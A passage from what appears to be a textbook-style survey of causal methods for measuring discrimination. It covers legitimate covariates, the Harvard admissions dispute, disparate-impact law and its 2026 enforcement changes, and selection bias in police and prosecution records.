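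The public records contain no credit scores, so Rajamanickam inferred them from the interest rate when a loan was approved and from the stated reasons when it was refused. This mediator therefore depends partly on the decision it is supposed to explain, so part of the direct effect could be counted as indirect. On average, minorities made up 58% of the neighbourhood for Black applicants and 27% for white applicants. If race influenced where people live, the neighbourhood covariates are mediators too, and Rajamanickam acknowledges that reclassifying them would increase the indirect share. The printed formula for the estimator also reverses the signs of the usual doubly robust corrections, so the estimator adjusts in the wrong direction unless the software differs from the paper.

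Without the two proofs, the 1.9 points are an estimate of how much more often lenders refuse Black applicants than white applicants with similar recorded finances and neighbourhoods. This benchmark analysis is evidence of direct discrimination only to the extent that the records contain the information lenders used. The 77% depends on the same condition, so it does not establish how much of the gap would remain if lenders stopped discriminating.

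## Which covariates may justify a difference

Rajamanickam attributes most of the racial gap in mortgage refusals to applicants' finances, but that does not settle whether lenders are justified in relying on them. All the formulas so far are defined for a given list of legitimate covariates, and the choice of list can determine whether the lenders' decisions count as fair.

Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply to an employer, and 60% of the men and 40% of the women have five years' experience. Interviewers pass 80% of experienced men and 40% of other men, but only 60% of experienced women and 20% of other women. Every applicant has a 10% chance of being hired, plus 20 percentage points for experience and 50 for passing the interview. The person who makes the final decision does not look at sex. The employer hires 54% of the men and 36% of the women. If there are no hidden common causes,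 this gap can be divided among three causal paths.

| Path | Effect of being a woman, in points |
|---|---|
| Sex → experience → hiring | −4 |
| Sex → experience → interview → hiring | −4 |
| Sex → interview → hiring | −10 |
| All paths | −18 |

An analyst who holds no covariates fixed finds a gap of 18 points. Holding experience fixed reduces it to 10, and also holding the interview result fixed reduces it to zero.

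### Ways of writing the list

Faisal Kamiran, Indrė Žliobaitė and Toon Calders (2013), in *Quantifying explainable discrimination and removing illegal discrimination in automated decision making*, list explanatory variables and calculate how much of the gap they account for:

explained gap = Σ_w r(w) × (P(W=w | A=1) − P(W=w | A=0))

Here r(w) is the plain average of the two groups' rates at w. With experience as the explanatory variable, r is 65% for experienced applicants and 25% for the others, so the formula counts 8 of the 18 points as explained and the other 10 as discrimination. Because r averages the two groups, the method can miss opposite biases. At the bank in table two, it counts the whole 30-point gap as explained, although the bank treats the groups differently in both regions.

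Niki Kilbertus, Mateo Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, use a causal graph instead. They call a variable resolving if the sensitive attribute influences it in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. Discrimination is unresolved if some path of arrows leads from the attribute to the decision without passing through a resolving variable. Babak Salimi and colleagues (2019), in *Interventional Fairness*, use the term admissible attributes, and call a decision justifiably fair if changing the sensitive attribute would not alter the distribution of outcomes once we set the admissible attributes, alone or together with any others. On a graph, this is much the same test. If only experience counts as resolving or admissible, the employer fails both versions because the sensitive attribute also affects the decision through the interview.

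Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues also offer the opposite kind of list, one of proxies, which are variables that must not carry the attribute's influence. All other variables are acceptable by default. If nobody has classified the interview result, the employer therefore fails the test for resolving variables but passes the test for proxies. If someone labels the interview result a proxy, the remedy is drastic, because the decision must then not respond to it at all.

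Listing paths instead of variables allows finer distinctions. Razieh Nabi and Ilya Shpitser, in *Fair Inference on Outcomes* (2018), require the effect along forbidden paths to be close to zero. Silvia Chiappa, in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2019), asks whether each person would have received the same decision if the attribute had been different along the forbidden paths only. The employer could keep the interview, and the advantage it gives to experienced applicants, but would have to correct for the interviewers' harsher treatment of women. No list of variables can express this, because listing the interview permits every path through it. However, some lists of paths define effects that data can't generally identify, such as a list that permits experience to affect hiring directly but not through the interview.

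Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *On Testing for Discrimination Using Causal Models*, let a regulator decide which inputs may justify a difference. A bank asks the regulator to allow certain inputs, such as salary, and has to make a business case for each. It might show that without salary its decisions would be so bad that it would stop lending. The regulator then changes the sensitive attribute in an applicant's data, keeps the allowed inputs fixed, recalculates the rest, and checks that the decision stays the same. The test must hold for every applicant, not just on average.

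The employer passes this test whatever is on the list, because an interview result is a recorded input and changing the sex on a form doesn't change it. Chockler and Halpern therefore add a check for proxies: an input that is not allowed must not reveal more about the sensitive attribute than the allowed inputs already do. Women are 40% of the experienced applicants but 57% of those who failed the interview, so the employer fails the check unless the regulator sets a generous threshold. Chockler and Halpern also warn that an allowed variable can contain more information than its name suggests. A bank could change the last digit of each recorded salary to 0 for men and 1 for women, and then decide by sex while appearing to decide by salary.

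In *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2023) classify each path as permitted or not under business necessity, the American legal defence for such practices. They point out that earlier work on paths does not limit the effects a permitted path may carry. They propose that a prediction should transmit exactly as much along a permitted path as the real outcome does. Suppose the employer's percentages are predicted chances of doing well in the job, and five years' experience really raises that chance by 5 points, not 20. The first path should then carry −1 point instead of −4, so the employer is relying too heavily on a legitimate covariate.

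Plečko and Bareinboim's conditions ensure statistical parity if no path is permitted, and lead to predictive parity if all are. Under predictive parity, people with the same prediction have the same rate of the real outcome in both groups. The two standards usually conflict, and the proposal recasts that conflict as a choice of which paths to permit. It also depends on an unbiased record of the outcome. If supervisors underrate women, a prediction that reproduces their ratings will satisfy the conditions.

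The table compares the verdicts on the employer.

| Approach | Experience accepted, no ruling on the interview | Interview result accepted too |
|---|---|---|
| Explanatory variables | 10 points unexplained | Nothing unexplained |
| Resolving variables, admissible attributes | Unfair | Fair |
| Proxies | Fair | Fair |
| Permitted paths | Unfair | Unfair, unless sex → interview → hiring is itself permitted |
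| Allowed variables | Passes the switch of sex, fails the proxy check | Passes both |
| Business necessity | Unfair | Depends on whether each effect matches job performance |

Allowing more variables usually makes the test more lenient, but Chockler and Halpern construct an exception. In their example, women have low salaries and low impulsivity, men have high salaries and high impulsivity, and the bank approves anyone with a high salary or low impulsivity. This approves everyone, so the bank is fair when no variables are allowed. If the regulator allows salary, the test changes a woman's sex, and with it her impulsivity, but keeps her salary low. The bank would refuse the resulting impulsive, poorly paid man, so it fails the test. Men's higher salaries had offset women's lower impulsivity, but once salary is allowed, the advantage women get from low impulsivity counts as an unjustified effect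 of sex.

### Omitted and included covariates

Leaving out a legitimate covariate makes a fair decision-maker look biased. If experience is legitimate, an analyst who ignores it would blame the employer for 8 points of the gap that the employer can justify. The opposite error is to control for a variable through which the discrimination operates, which the legal scholar Ian Ayres named included-variable bias. The interview result is an example, because holding it fixed makes the whole gap vanish.

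Both errors are hard to avoid in a regression with dozens of controls. Jung and colleagues propose risk-adjusted regression for decisions with a measurable aim. The analyst first uses all available covariates to estimate each person's risk, such as the chance of default, and then compares decisions across groups, holding only that risk fixed. Finally, the analyst tests how much errors in the risk estimates could change the result. Under this method, a covariate justifies a difference only to the extent that it predicts what the decision-maker is supposed to care about.

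At the bank in table one, the approval gap between the groups is zero when region is held fixed. Suppose 10% of applicants in each region would default. Everyone then has the same risk, so adjusting for risk leaves the whole raw gap, with group 1's approval rate 24 percentage points lower. If instead 5% would default in region 1 and 25% in region 2, applicants with the same risk are all in the same region, and the risk-adjusted gap is zero. The approval records are identical in the two cases, so only information about repayment can distinguish them.

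Jung and colleagues applied the method to 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York, in which officers decided whether to frisk someone for weapons. Conventional regressions substantially understated the racial disparities.

Risk adjustment is a good remedy for controls that are irrelevant to the aim, but not for those that are relevant for unjust reasons. If discrimination by earlier employers left members of group 1 with less savings, and people with less savings default more often, the resulting gap counts as justified under risk adjustment. The method also requires fairly recorded outcomes.

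### Harvard's personal rating

The choice of controls was central to a 2014 lawsuit against Harvard by Students for Fair Admissions, a group opposed to considering race in admissions. The group claimed, among other things, that Harvard discriminated against Asian American applicants. Admissions officers gave every applicant a personal rating for qualities such as kindness, courage and leadership, based on essays, recommendations and interviews. On average, Asian American applicants had higher academic ratings than white applicants but lower personal ratings.

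The group's expert, the economist Peter Arcidiacono, left the personal rating out of his preferred model because he believed that race influenced it. He also excluded recruited athletes, the children of alumni and staff, and other applicants whom Harvard admitted at unusually high rates. In one of his illustrations, an Asian American man with a 25% chance of admission would have had a 35% chance if he had been white. Arcidiacono, Josh Kinsler and Tyler Ransom later published similar estimates in *Asian American Discrimination in Harvard Admissions* (2022). In their preferred model, Harvard's admission rate for Asian Americans would have been 19% higher without the penalty, an increase of roughly one percentage point from the actual rate of about 5%.

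Harvard's expert, the economist David Card, kept the personal rating and the special categories of applicant, fitted a separate model for each year, and added controls such as parents' occupations. He estimated an average effect of less than a tenth of a percentage point, which was not statistically significant. Without the personal rating, his model showed a statistically significant penalty of about a third of a percentage point.

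The rating therefore explained only part of the disagreement. Adding it to the model of Arcidiacono and his co-authors removed less than half of the penalty, and removing it from Card's model produced a much smaller penalty than theirs. The other choices about whom to include and what to control for also mattered.

Whether to control for the rating depends on why it differed. Officers may have scored the same file lower when the applicant was Asian American, in which case controlling for the rating hides discrimination by Harvard. Teachers and counsellors may have written less warmly about Asian American pupils, so the bias entered before Harvard saw the file. Or the applicants may have differed in qualities that Harvard was entitled to value and that the other variables did not capture, in which case leaving the rating out produces an estimated penalty that does not exist. The admissions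 data were not enough to tell these explanations apart.

In 2019, district judge Allison Burroughs, who heard both experts, found no intentional discrimination against Asian Americans. She thought race might have affected recommendations and other inputs to the ratings. An appeals court upheld her ruling in 2020. The Supreme Court ruled against Harvard in 2023 for giving any weight to race, and did not resolve the dispute over the personal rating. The majority cited a finding that considering race reduced the number of Asian Americans admitted by 11.1%, but that figure measures the effect of preferences for other groups, not of the personal rating.

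### Direct and indirect effects in law

American law distinguishes disparate treatment, treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, from disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral rule disproportionately excludes a group without sufficient justification. Plečko and Bareinboim map disparate treatment onto direct effects and disparate impact onto indirect ones, with business necessity determining which indirect effects an employer may defend. European Union law makes a similar distinction. Direct discrimination is treating someone less favourably, on a protected ground, than another person in a comparable situation. Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral criterion puts a group at a particular disadvantage, unless the criterion serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

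The mapping is a useful first approximation, but it fails in several kinds of case. If a bank refuses applicants from region 2 in order to avoid group 1, it affects the group only through region, so the effect is indirect in the graph. American law still classifies the refusal as disparate treatment, because the bank chose the criterion for its effect on the group. Pregnancy is a mediator between sex and a refusal to hire, so that effect is also indirect, yet the EU's Court of Justice held in *Dekker* (1990) that refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant is direct sex discrimination. Congress had reached a similar result by statute in 1978.

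Disparate impact does not even require race to have an effect. JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies* (2026) traces the doctrine to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which a North Carolina power company required a high-school diploma or passing scores on general aptitude tests for its better jobs. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in the state had completed high school, compared with 12% of Black men. The Supreme Court asked what the requirement did and whether it measured the ability to do the work, not how much of that difference came from race, family circumstances or segregated schools. Employees without diplomas had been doing the work satisfactorily. In causal terms, the treatment in a disparate impact case is the employer's practice, and the outcome is the gap between groups.

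Courts also consider alternatives, which a list of covariates cannot represent. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 wrote disparate impact into Title VII, the US federal law on employment discrimination. Under the act, an employer that proves business necessity can still lose if it refuses to adopt an alternative that serves its needs with less impact. The EU test of necessary means plays a similar role. A variable that is legitimate in principle may therefore still be measured or weighted in a way that is not justified.

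Under EU law, an employer can rarely justify direct discrimination, apart from exceptions such as genuine job requirements, and a claimant need not prove intent. American disparate treatment claims generally depend on the employer's motive, so an unconscious bias that produces a clear direct effect may be harder to litigate in the United States.

### American enforcement in late 2026

Disparate impact remains part of Title VII, but the federal government has largely stopped enforcing it. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give such cases low priority. In June 2026 the Justice Department announced an opinion in which its Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, are unconstitutional. The office argues that holding employers liable for unequal outcomes without regard to likely intent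 pushes them to make decisions by race.

According to Sullivan & Cromwell's *DOJ Issues Opinion on Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026), the opinion would require plaintiffs to show which practice caused the gap and to identify an equally effective alternative with less impact. Employers would only have to show that the practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and the opinion presumes that background checks, aptitude tests and SAT scores are related to the job. Almost any covariate with a plausible link to the work would then be legitimate. Duke Power could well have met that standard, because it adopted its requirements believing they would improve its workforce.

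The opinion does not bind courts. In a reply to it, the law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson argue that the doctrine is in the text of the statute, that it has never required racial proportionality, and that the opinion gives no evidence that the doctrine forces employers to discriminate (abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact*, 2026). Their argument about the text is strong, but the Supreme Court has not yet decided whether the doctrine is constitutional. Private plaintiffs can still sue, and state laws still apply, as National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes.

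In late October the EEOC rescinded its 2012 guidance on how employers may use arrest and conviction records, one of the covariates that Chockler and Halpern single out as contested. The EEOC may also withdraw its older hiring guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* describes a proposal to do so that was under review at the White House. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the Federal Trade Commission has given up disparate impact cases on the ground that they exceed its authority.

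The change is greater for organisations that receive federal money, which Title VI of the Civil Rights Act covers. The Supreme Court decided in 2001 that private individuals cannot sue under the Title VI rules on disparate impact, so those rules depend on the agencies to enforce them. The Transportation Department said in June that it was rescinding its rule, as Claims Journal reported in *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026). The Education Department followed in July. Ma (2026), in *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, notes that the department had used the standard most prominently against school discipline policies under which Black pupils were more likely to be suspended or expelled. The health department did the same in a final rule, which KFF discusses in *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination*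 (2026).

In a pending case, the Supreme Court will decide whether a group must show disproportionate harm to prove intentional discrimination (Balingit, *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*, 2026). Parents in Montgomery County, Maryland, say the district designed a race-neutral policy for its selective schools to disadvantage Asian American children. The case was originally dismissed because those children were not underrepresented compared with their share of applicants. That comparison included no covariates for merit. If Asian American applicants were better qualified on average, they could be penalized and still be admitted in proportion to their share of applicants.

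### Narrow and broad lists

The argument for a narrow list is that past injustice shapes qualifications. The employer in the opening example hires 54% of its male applicants and 36% of its female applicants. If this is everyone's first chance to gain a certain kind of experience, the next employer to ask for that experience will find it 18 percentage points less common among the women. Ten of those points come from bias among the first employer's interviewers. An auditor who accepts experience as legitimate will clear the second employer, and the earlier bias will continue to affect women's careers even though nobody at the second firm treated women differently. If every institution may rely on qualifications shaped by earlier ones, each can pass its audit while together they perpetuate the original injustice.

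Defenders of a broad list reply that a decision-maker should answer only for its own conduct. The second employer did not conduct the interviews, may have no way of knowing about them, and needs experienced staff. If it must ignore experience, it suffers for someone else's wrong, and perhaps its customers do too. In lending, such a rule can harm the people it is meant to help, because borrowers who can't repay a loan end up worse off. Schools, taxes and public programmes may also spread the cost of repair more fairly than rules for whichever firm happens to be hiring.

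This disagreement is partly about what a finding of unfairness is for. The second employer has a good defence if the purpose is to assign blame. But if the purpose is to identify where a society could interrupt an inherited disadvantage, the employer's innocence matters less than whether it can reasonably change its practice. Measuring direct and indirect effects will not settle which purpose an audit should serve.

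The principle that decision-makers answer only for their own conduct justifies fewer covariates than its defenders sometimes assume, because a covariate recorded before the final decision can still be the decision-maker's own work. The principle does not excuse the first employer, whose own staff conducted the biased interviews, even if the manager who made the final decision followed the scores exactly. It also would not excuse Harvard if its officers marked down Asian American applicants, though it might if the bias came from teachers' letters.

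Agreement is also possible when a covariate is useful but unjustly distributed. An employer that requires five years' experience because it wants a particular skill could test for the skill instead. If the test predicts performance as well and women do better on it than their years of experience suggest, the employer loses nothing by switching. The requirement to consider less harmful alternatives calls for this kind of change, whether or not the employer is to blame for the difference in experience.

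## Data on people who have already been selected

An audit of hiring can start from everyone who applied, but an audit of police or prosecutors usually starts from people whom officers have already stopped or arrested. Police departments rarely keep records of the people an officer noticed but did not stop. If officers stop people partly because of race, the records contain a different mix of situations for each group, and comparing what happened after the stop can hide discrimination or reverse its apparent direction.

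Suppose officers have 200 encounters with white civilians and 200 with minority civilians, where an encounter is any time an officer notices someone. In each group, 100 encounters involve a serious offense, such as assault, and 100 involve a minor one, such as jaywalking. Officers stop everyone in the serious encounters, but in the minor ones they stop only minority civilians.

| | White civilians | Minority civilians |
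|---|---|---|
| Force in serious encounters | 20 of 100 stops | 24 of 100 stops |
| Force in minor encounters | No stops | 2 of 100 stops |
| Force per stop | 20% (20 of 100) | 13% (26 of 200) |
| Force per encounter | 10% (20 of 200) | 13% (26 of 200) |

Officers use more force against minority civilians than against white civilians in serious encounters, and in minor encounters only minority civilians face any risk of force. But the police records contain only the stops, so they show force in 20% of white cases and 13% of minority cases. The minority rate is lower because it includes 100 minor stops, which rarely involve force. An analyst might wrongly conclude from these rates that officers go easier on minorities. Equal rates in the records would not show equal treatment either. Both would be 20% if officers used force in 38 of the 100 serious stops of minority civilians, almost twice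 the white rate.

If the records included how serious each encounter was, the analyst could find the 4-point gap in serious stops. Positivity would still fail for minor stops, because none of them involve white people.

### Four kinds of encounter

Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, analyse this problem by asking what an officer would have done if a comparable person of another race had been in the same place, doing the same thing. Let S=1 if the officer makes a stop. Let S(1) be the decision the officer would make about a minority civilian, and S(0) the decision about a white civilian. Every encounter then belongs to one of four types, which statisticians call principal strata.

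| | Would stop a white civilian | Would not stop a white civilian |
|---|---|---|
| Would stop a minority civilian | Always-stop | Anti-minority stop |
| Would not stop a minority civilian | Anti-white stop | Never-stop |

In the example, serious encounters are always-stops and minor ones are anti-minority stops. The white records contain only always-stops, while the minority records are split evenly between the two. Adding covariates does not generally solve the problem, because nobody can tell from a record whether the officer would have stopped a white person in the same circumstances.

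Knox and colleagues make four assumptions:

1. Officers use no force without a stop, and they record every stop that involves force.
2. Officers never stop a white civilian whom they would have let pass as a minority civilian, so there are no anti-white stops.
3. With race held fixed, force is at least as likely in always-stops as in anti-minority stops.
4. Among encounters with the same covariates, race is unconfounded, so officers meet minority and white civilians in the same kinds of situation.

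The fourth assumption is ordinary unconfoundedness at the start of the encounter. Knox and colleagues don't defend it as realistic, but use it to show that the records are misleading even when it holds.

### The bias and its correction

Let ρ be the share of minority stops that officers would not have made if the civilian had been white. For the minority civilians in the records, the effect of race on the whole encounter, stop and force together, is

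effect = gap in the records + ρ × rate of force in white stops

The second term corrects an assumption behind ordinary regression, that each of these civilians, if white, would have faced the risk of force found in white stops. For a share ρ of them, the risk would have been zero, because the officer would not have stopped them. In the example, ρ is one half, so the effect is −7 + 0.5 × 20 = +3 percentage points. Whenever ρ is above zero and officers use any force against white civilians, an ordinary regression on the records underestimates this effect.

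The average effect over everyone in the records, including white civilians, is harder to determine. It depends on how often officers would use force against minority civilians in always-stops, and the records don't separate those stops from the others. With ρ at one half, the 13% average allows a rate in always-stops from 13%, if force is equally common in both kinds of stop, to 26%, if all the force occurs in always-stops. The average effect therefore lies between −0.3 and +4.0 points, and its true value in the example is 3.3. Knox and colleagues prove that such bounds are sharp, so narrowing them requires more data or stronger assumptions.

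Knox and colleagues then reanalysed about 5 million pedestrian stops that New York police recorded from 2003 to 2013. The economist Roland Fryer had analysed these data in *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Differences in Police Use of Force* (2019), using a regression that controlled for precinct, time, the civilian's behaviour and other circumstances. They kept his main model and set ρ to about a third, which they derived from a 2007 study by Andrew Gelman, Jeffrey Fagan and Alex Kiss.

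| Effect of race in New York stops | Regression alone | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Extra handcuffings per 1,000 stops, Black civilians | 3.9 | At least 15.5 |
| Extra handcuffings per 1,000 stops, Hispanic civilians | 0.4 | At least 13.0 |
| Black and Hispanic civilians handcuffed because of race | 10,000 | 56,000 |
| Black and Hispanic civilians on whom officers laid hands because of race | 75,000 | 307,000 |
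| Share of all force against these groups that was discriminatory | 10% | 39% |

Of the 307,000 cases in the fourth row, 232,000 come from the correction, so the result's reliability depends on the estimate of ρ. Gelman and his co-authors compared stops in 1998 and 1999 with each group's earlier arrests. Knox and colleagues regard the resulting estimate of ρ for Black civilians, 0.32, as conservative because past discrimination probably inflated those arrests. A second study, by Sharad Goel, Justin Rao and Ravi Shroff, found that stops of white people turned up evidence of the suspected crime more often than similar stops of Black people, which implies a ρ of at least 0.34. The agreement is encouraging, but both studies relied on New York stop records. If ρ were half as large, the correction would also halve, leaving about 191,000 cases, two and a half times the uncorrected number.

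The corrected figures also count all force in an anti-minority stop as discriminatory, even if the officer would have treated anyone in that stop the same way. This is reasonable for measuring the harm civilians suffered because of their race over the whole encounter, but it does not isolate bias in the decision to use force.

A better remedy is to record the encounters that don't lead to a stop. Knox and colleagues suggest drawing a random sample of passing cars from highway speed cameras and linking the number plates to police records. An analyst could then calculate force per encounter, as in the last row of the first table. Some events, such as shootings, would probably be too rare to study this way.

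### The second decision-maker

Gaebler and colleagues ask a narrower question, whether someone who acts after the selection discriminates. For example, after police arrest a suspect, a prosecutor reads the file and decides whether to press charges. The treatment is the suspect's race as the prosecutor perceives it. The arrest came after the officer perceived the suspect's race but before the prosecutor did, so it is already fixed when the prosecutor decides, like the suspect's criminal record.

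With S=1 now meaning an arrest, the second-stage effect is

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | S=1]

where Y(a) is the prosecutor's decision if the file presents the suspect as a member of group a. Subset ignorability is the condition

Y(a) ⊥ A | X, S=1

for each a. It requires unconfoundedness only among arrested people. If positivity also holds among them, Gaebler and colleagues prove that the second-stage effect equals

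Σₓ P(X=x | S=1) × (E[Y | A=1, X=x, S=1] − E[Y | A=0, X=x, S=1])

The proof is the usual derivation of the ATE with S=1 added to every condition. Conditional parity among the arrested then implies that perceived race had no average effect on whether they were charged, no matter how discriminatory the arrests were.

Gaebler and colleagues illustrate the result with a simulation. Officers see whether a person is taking part in a drug deal, make arrests that depend partly on race, and write biased reports. Prosecutors see only race, criminal history and the report. The simulation generated 10,000 datasets of 100,000 people for each of 25 combinations of bias in arrests and in charging. When the analysis included everything prosecutors saw, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect 94% to 96% of the time. When it left out the officer's report, they contained it 1% to 30% of the time,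 and the estimates were too low on average for every combination.

The error in the second result is small. According to the simulation's equations, omitting the report lowers the estimate by only about 2 percentage points, while the true effect is between 20 and 40. The intervals miss the true effect because they are very narrow, since each dataset contains more than 20,000 arrests. The error would be larger if the missing document mattered more to prosecutors or differed more between the groups.

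### Felony charges in one county

Gaebler and colleagues applied the method to felony arrests in a large US county from 2013 to 2019. The analysis of race covered 25,918 cases and the analysis of gender 34,871. The records included the alleged offences, criminal history, place and time, and whether there was a weapon, gang involvement or body-camera footage.

| | Charged | Charged | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
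|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Black: 51% | White: 50% | −0.008 (−0.018 to 0.002) |
| Gender | Men: 51% | Women: 45% | 0.025 (0.014 to 0.037) |

Prosecutors charged Black suspects about as often as similar white suspects, and men slightly more often than similar women. The model predicted charging well. Given a randomly chosen charged case and a randomly chosen uncharged case, it gave the charged case the higher probability 86% of the time. But the data lacked some information that prosecutors see, such as forensic evidence, so subset ignorability probably doesn't hold exactly.

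Gaebler and colleagues used Cinelli and Hazlett's method to test how much a hidden cause could change their estimates, comparing its strength with that of recorded covariates. A hidden cause as strong as criminal history or the presence of a weapon could not change the sign of either estimate. One as strong as the alleged offences or the district could easily change the sign for race and could nearly do so for gender. In the most extreme comparison, the hidden cause was as strong as every covariate except the alleged offences, and the effect of race could then exceed 13 percentage points.

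Gaebler and colleagues conclude that race and gender have limited effects on charging in this county. Even a fairly weak hidden cause can change the sign of the estimate for race, −0.008, so the size of the possible change matters more than the sign. The analysis already holds the case file fixed, which makes a hidden cause as strong as nearly the whole file hard to imagine, so the study is good evidence against a large effect. It is weaker evidence against an effect of two or three points, since forensic evidence could matter a good deal and might differ between the groups. Results elsewhere vary. Gaebler and colleagues cite a study of nearly 40,000 federal cases in which prosecutors' use of charges with mandatory minimum sentences was a main source of the racial gap in sentences.

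Even if race truly had no effect on prosecutors' charging decisions, it could still have affected who was arrested. In 1,637 cases of alleged drug possession, prosecutors charged Black and white suspects at nearly the same rate, yet 62% of those they charged were Black, far above the Black share of the county's population. If police had discriminated in making these arrests, prosecutors would have carried the resulting disparity into the charges even while treating both groups equally.

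### Do the biases have to cancel?

Knox, Lowe and Mummolo replied to an early version of Gaebler and colleagues' paper in *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated* (August 2020). They argue that subset ignorability is a "knife-edge" condition, which holds only if unrelated quantities happen to balance. If race is unconfounded at the start of the encounter and there are no anti-white stops, subset ignorability requires officers to be exactly as likely to use force in anti-minority stops as in always-stops. In the opening example, officers use force against minority civilians in 2% of minor stops and 24% of serious ones, and these rates would have to be equal. If officers also meet the two groups in different situations, the bias from selection must exactly cancel the bias from omitted variables. Knox and colleagues add that if the relevant quantities were drawn from any smooth distribution,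 the probability of such a balance would be zero.

Suppose police have 100 serious and 100 minor encounters with each group. They arrest everyone in the serious encounters. In the minor ones, they arrest all the minority civilians but only 20 of the white civilians. The prosecutor bases decisions only on whether the encounter was serious or minor, which the file records.

| Suspects charged | White | Minority |
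|---|---|---|
| Serious offence in the file | 80% (80 of 100) | 80% (80 of 100) |
| Minor offence in the file | 30% (6 of 20) | 30% (30 of 100) |
| All arrests | 72% (86 of 120) | 55% (110 of 200) |

The arrests are heavily discriminatory and the overall charging rates are misleading, but comparing matching files still correctly shows that this prosecutor ignores race. Whatever led to the arrest can influence the prosecutor only through the file, which the analyst holds fixed, so the selection bias and the omitted-variable bias are both zero. Knox and colleagues' theorem still holds because the two biases sum to zero, but "cancel" is a poor description when there is no bias to offset.

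The argument about probability zero also proves too much, because it would rule out ordinary unconfoundedness, another exact equality that a random draw of quantities would almost never satisfy. We believe unconfoundedness in an experiment because we know how the researcher assigned the treatment, and we can believe subset ignorability when we know what the decision-maker read. Knox and colleagues in effect allow for this, since they accept that no selection bias arises if race does not affect the stop, or if no unrecorded factor affects both the stop and the later decision.

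The prosecutor's result also holds if the police are dishonest. If officers described half of the minor encounters with minority civilians as serious, the prosecutor would charge 135 minority suspects instead of 110. The second-stage effect would still be zero, and the officers would have caused the 25 extra charges. But if an officer also phoned the prosecutor to say how dangerous a suspect had seemed, something outside the file would affect both the arrest and the charge, and the bias could return.

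In the second case, the same officer makes the stop and then decides whether to use force. The officer's suspicion, fear or mood can affect both decisions, and the form the officer fills in afterwards records them poorly. Knox and colleagues' objection is convincing in this case, because subset ignorability would require stops made for different reasons to carry the same risk of force, and there is no reason to expect that.

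The second-stage effect is also hard to interpret, because the officer's perception of race would have to change between the stop and the use of force. Gaebler and colleagues suggest that this could happen if a driver handed over a licence with an unexpected name or spoke an unexpected dialect, but nothing like this happens in most encounters.

For this narrower effect, the direction of the bias depends on Knox and colleagues' third assumption, that anti-minority stops are no more violent than always-stops. In the opening example, if officers would use force in 2% of minor stops whatever the person's race, the second-stage effect is +2.7 points, but the difference in the records is −7. If the officers who make minor stops are instead unusually aggressive and would use force in 40% of them, again whatever the person's race, the second-stage effect is still +2.7 points, but the difference in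 the records is +12. The records then overstate bias in the decision to use force, although they still understate the effect of race on the whole encounter, which is 22 points for the minority civilians in the records. Knox and colleagues find the assumption highly plausible, but it would fail in a department where the officers quickest to stop minorities for little reason were also the quickest to use force.

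### What remains in dispute

The dispute has narrowed since 2020. According to Knox and colleagues, an early version of the paper by Gaebler and colleagues claimed that its results held whether there were two decision-makers or one. The version published in February 2022 says that discrimination is hard to measure when one person makes both decisions, and gives police use of force as an example. Knox and colleagues concede that they sometimes called their own assumptions "necessary" in a way that could mislead out of context.

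They still disagree about the point from which to measure the effect. Gaebler and colleagues point out that a study of all encounters is also a study of selected people, since a department may decide where to patrol based on a neighbourhood's racial composition. The total effect measured from one starting point is therefore a second-stage effect measured from an earlier one. Knox and colleagues accept that their method leaves out deployment, but see the encounter as a definite event in which one can imagine substituting another person. The right starting point depends on the purpose. Assessing a complaint about a prosecutor requires the second-stage effect, while a city that wants to know how much its policing harms minority residents needs at least the effect over the whole encounter.

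They also differ on what to do with imperfect records. Gaebler and colleagues would estimate the effect and test how sensitive the estimate is to omitted variables, while Knox and colleagues would report the range of effects compatible with weaker assumptions. The first approach suits a nearly complete case file, where the auditor can name what is missing. With stop records, an auditor would have to guess how strong an officer's unrecorded suspicion was, so reporting a range is safer.

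### Risk ratios and later work

Zhao, Keele and colleagues (2021), in *A Note on Posttreatment Selection in Studying Racial Discrimination in Policing*, warn that the effects of race among stopped people can be a misleading guide to its effects in general. Race may increase both the chance of a stop and the chance of force after one, yet have a negative average effect on force among the people in the records. In their model, this can happen only if officers stop some people because they are white, which Knox and colleagues rule out.

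They propose to compare the risk of force per encounter as a ratio, which avoids having to know how many encounters lead to a stop:

risk ratio = (rate of force in minority stops / rate of force in white stops) × (odds that a stop involves a minority civilian / odds that an encounter does)

In the opening example the first factor is 0.13/0.20, or 0.65. Two thirds of the stops but half of the encounters involve minority civilians, so the second factor is 2. The risk ratio is the product of the two factors, 1.3, which matches the ratio of 13% to 10% in the table. The method needs the first and fourth of Knox and colleagues' assumptions but not the other two.

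For Black and white civilians in New York, the stop records alone gave a ratio of 1.29. After adjustment, it ranged from 13.6, using a population survey of the metropolitan area, to 32.3, using a national survey of people's contacts with the police. Neither survey counts encounters, and Zhao and colleagues call them crude approximations. If patrols made the odds of encountering a Black civilian three times as high as the population survey implies, 13.6 would fall to about 4.5. Few covariates were available in both sources, so differences in location or behaviour may also inflate the adjusted ratio. The figure of 1.29 is better supported, as the true ratio is at least that high if race is unconfounded and officers stop Black civilians at least as readily as white ones.

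A precinct's residents can be a poor substitute for the people police encounter there. The precinct that covers Central Park had 25 recorded residents, so nearly everyone the police met there must have lived elsewhere. *Causal inference and racial bias in policing* (2024) proposes new causal quantities for such studies and stresses the value of mobility data, which show where people go, not just where they live.

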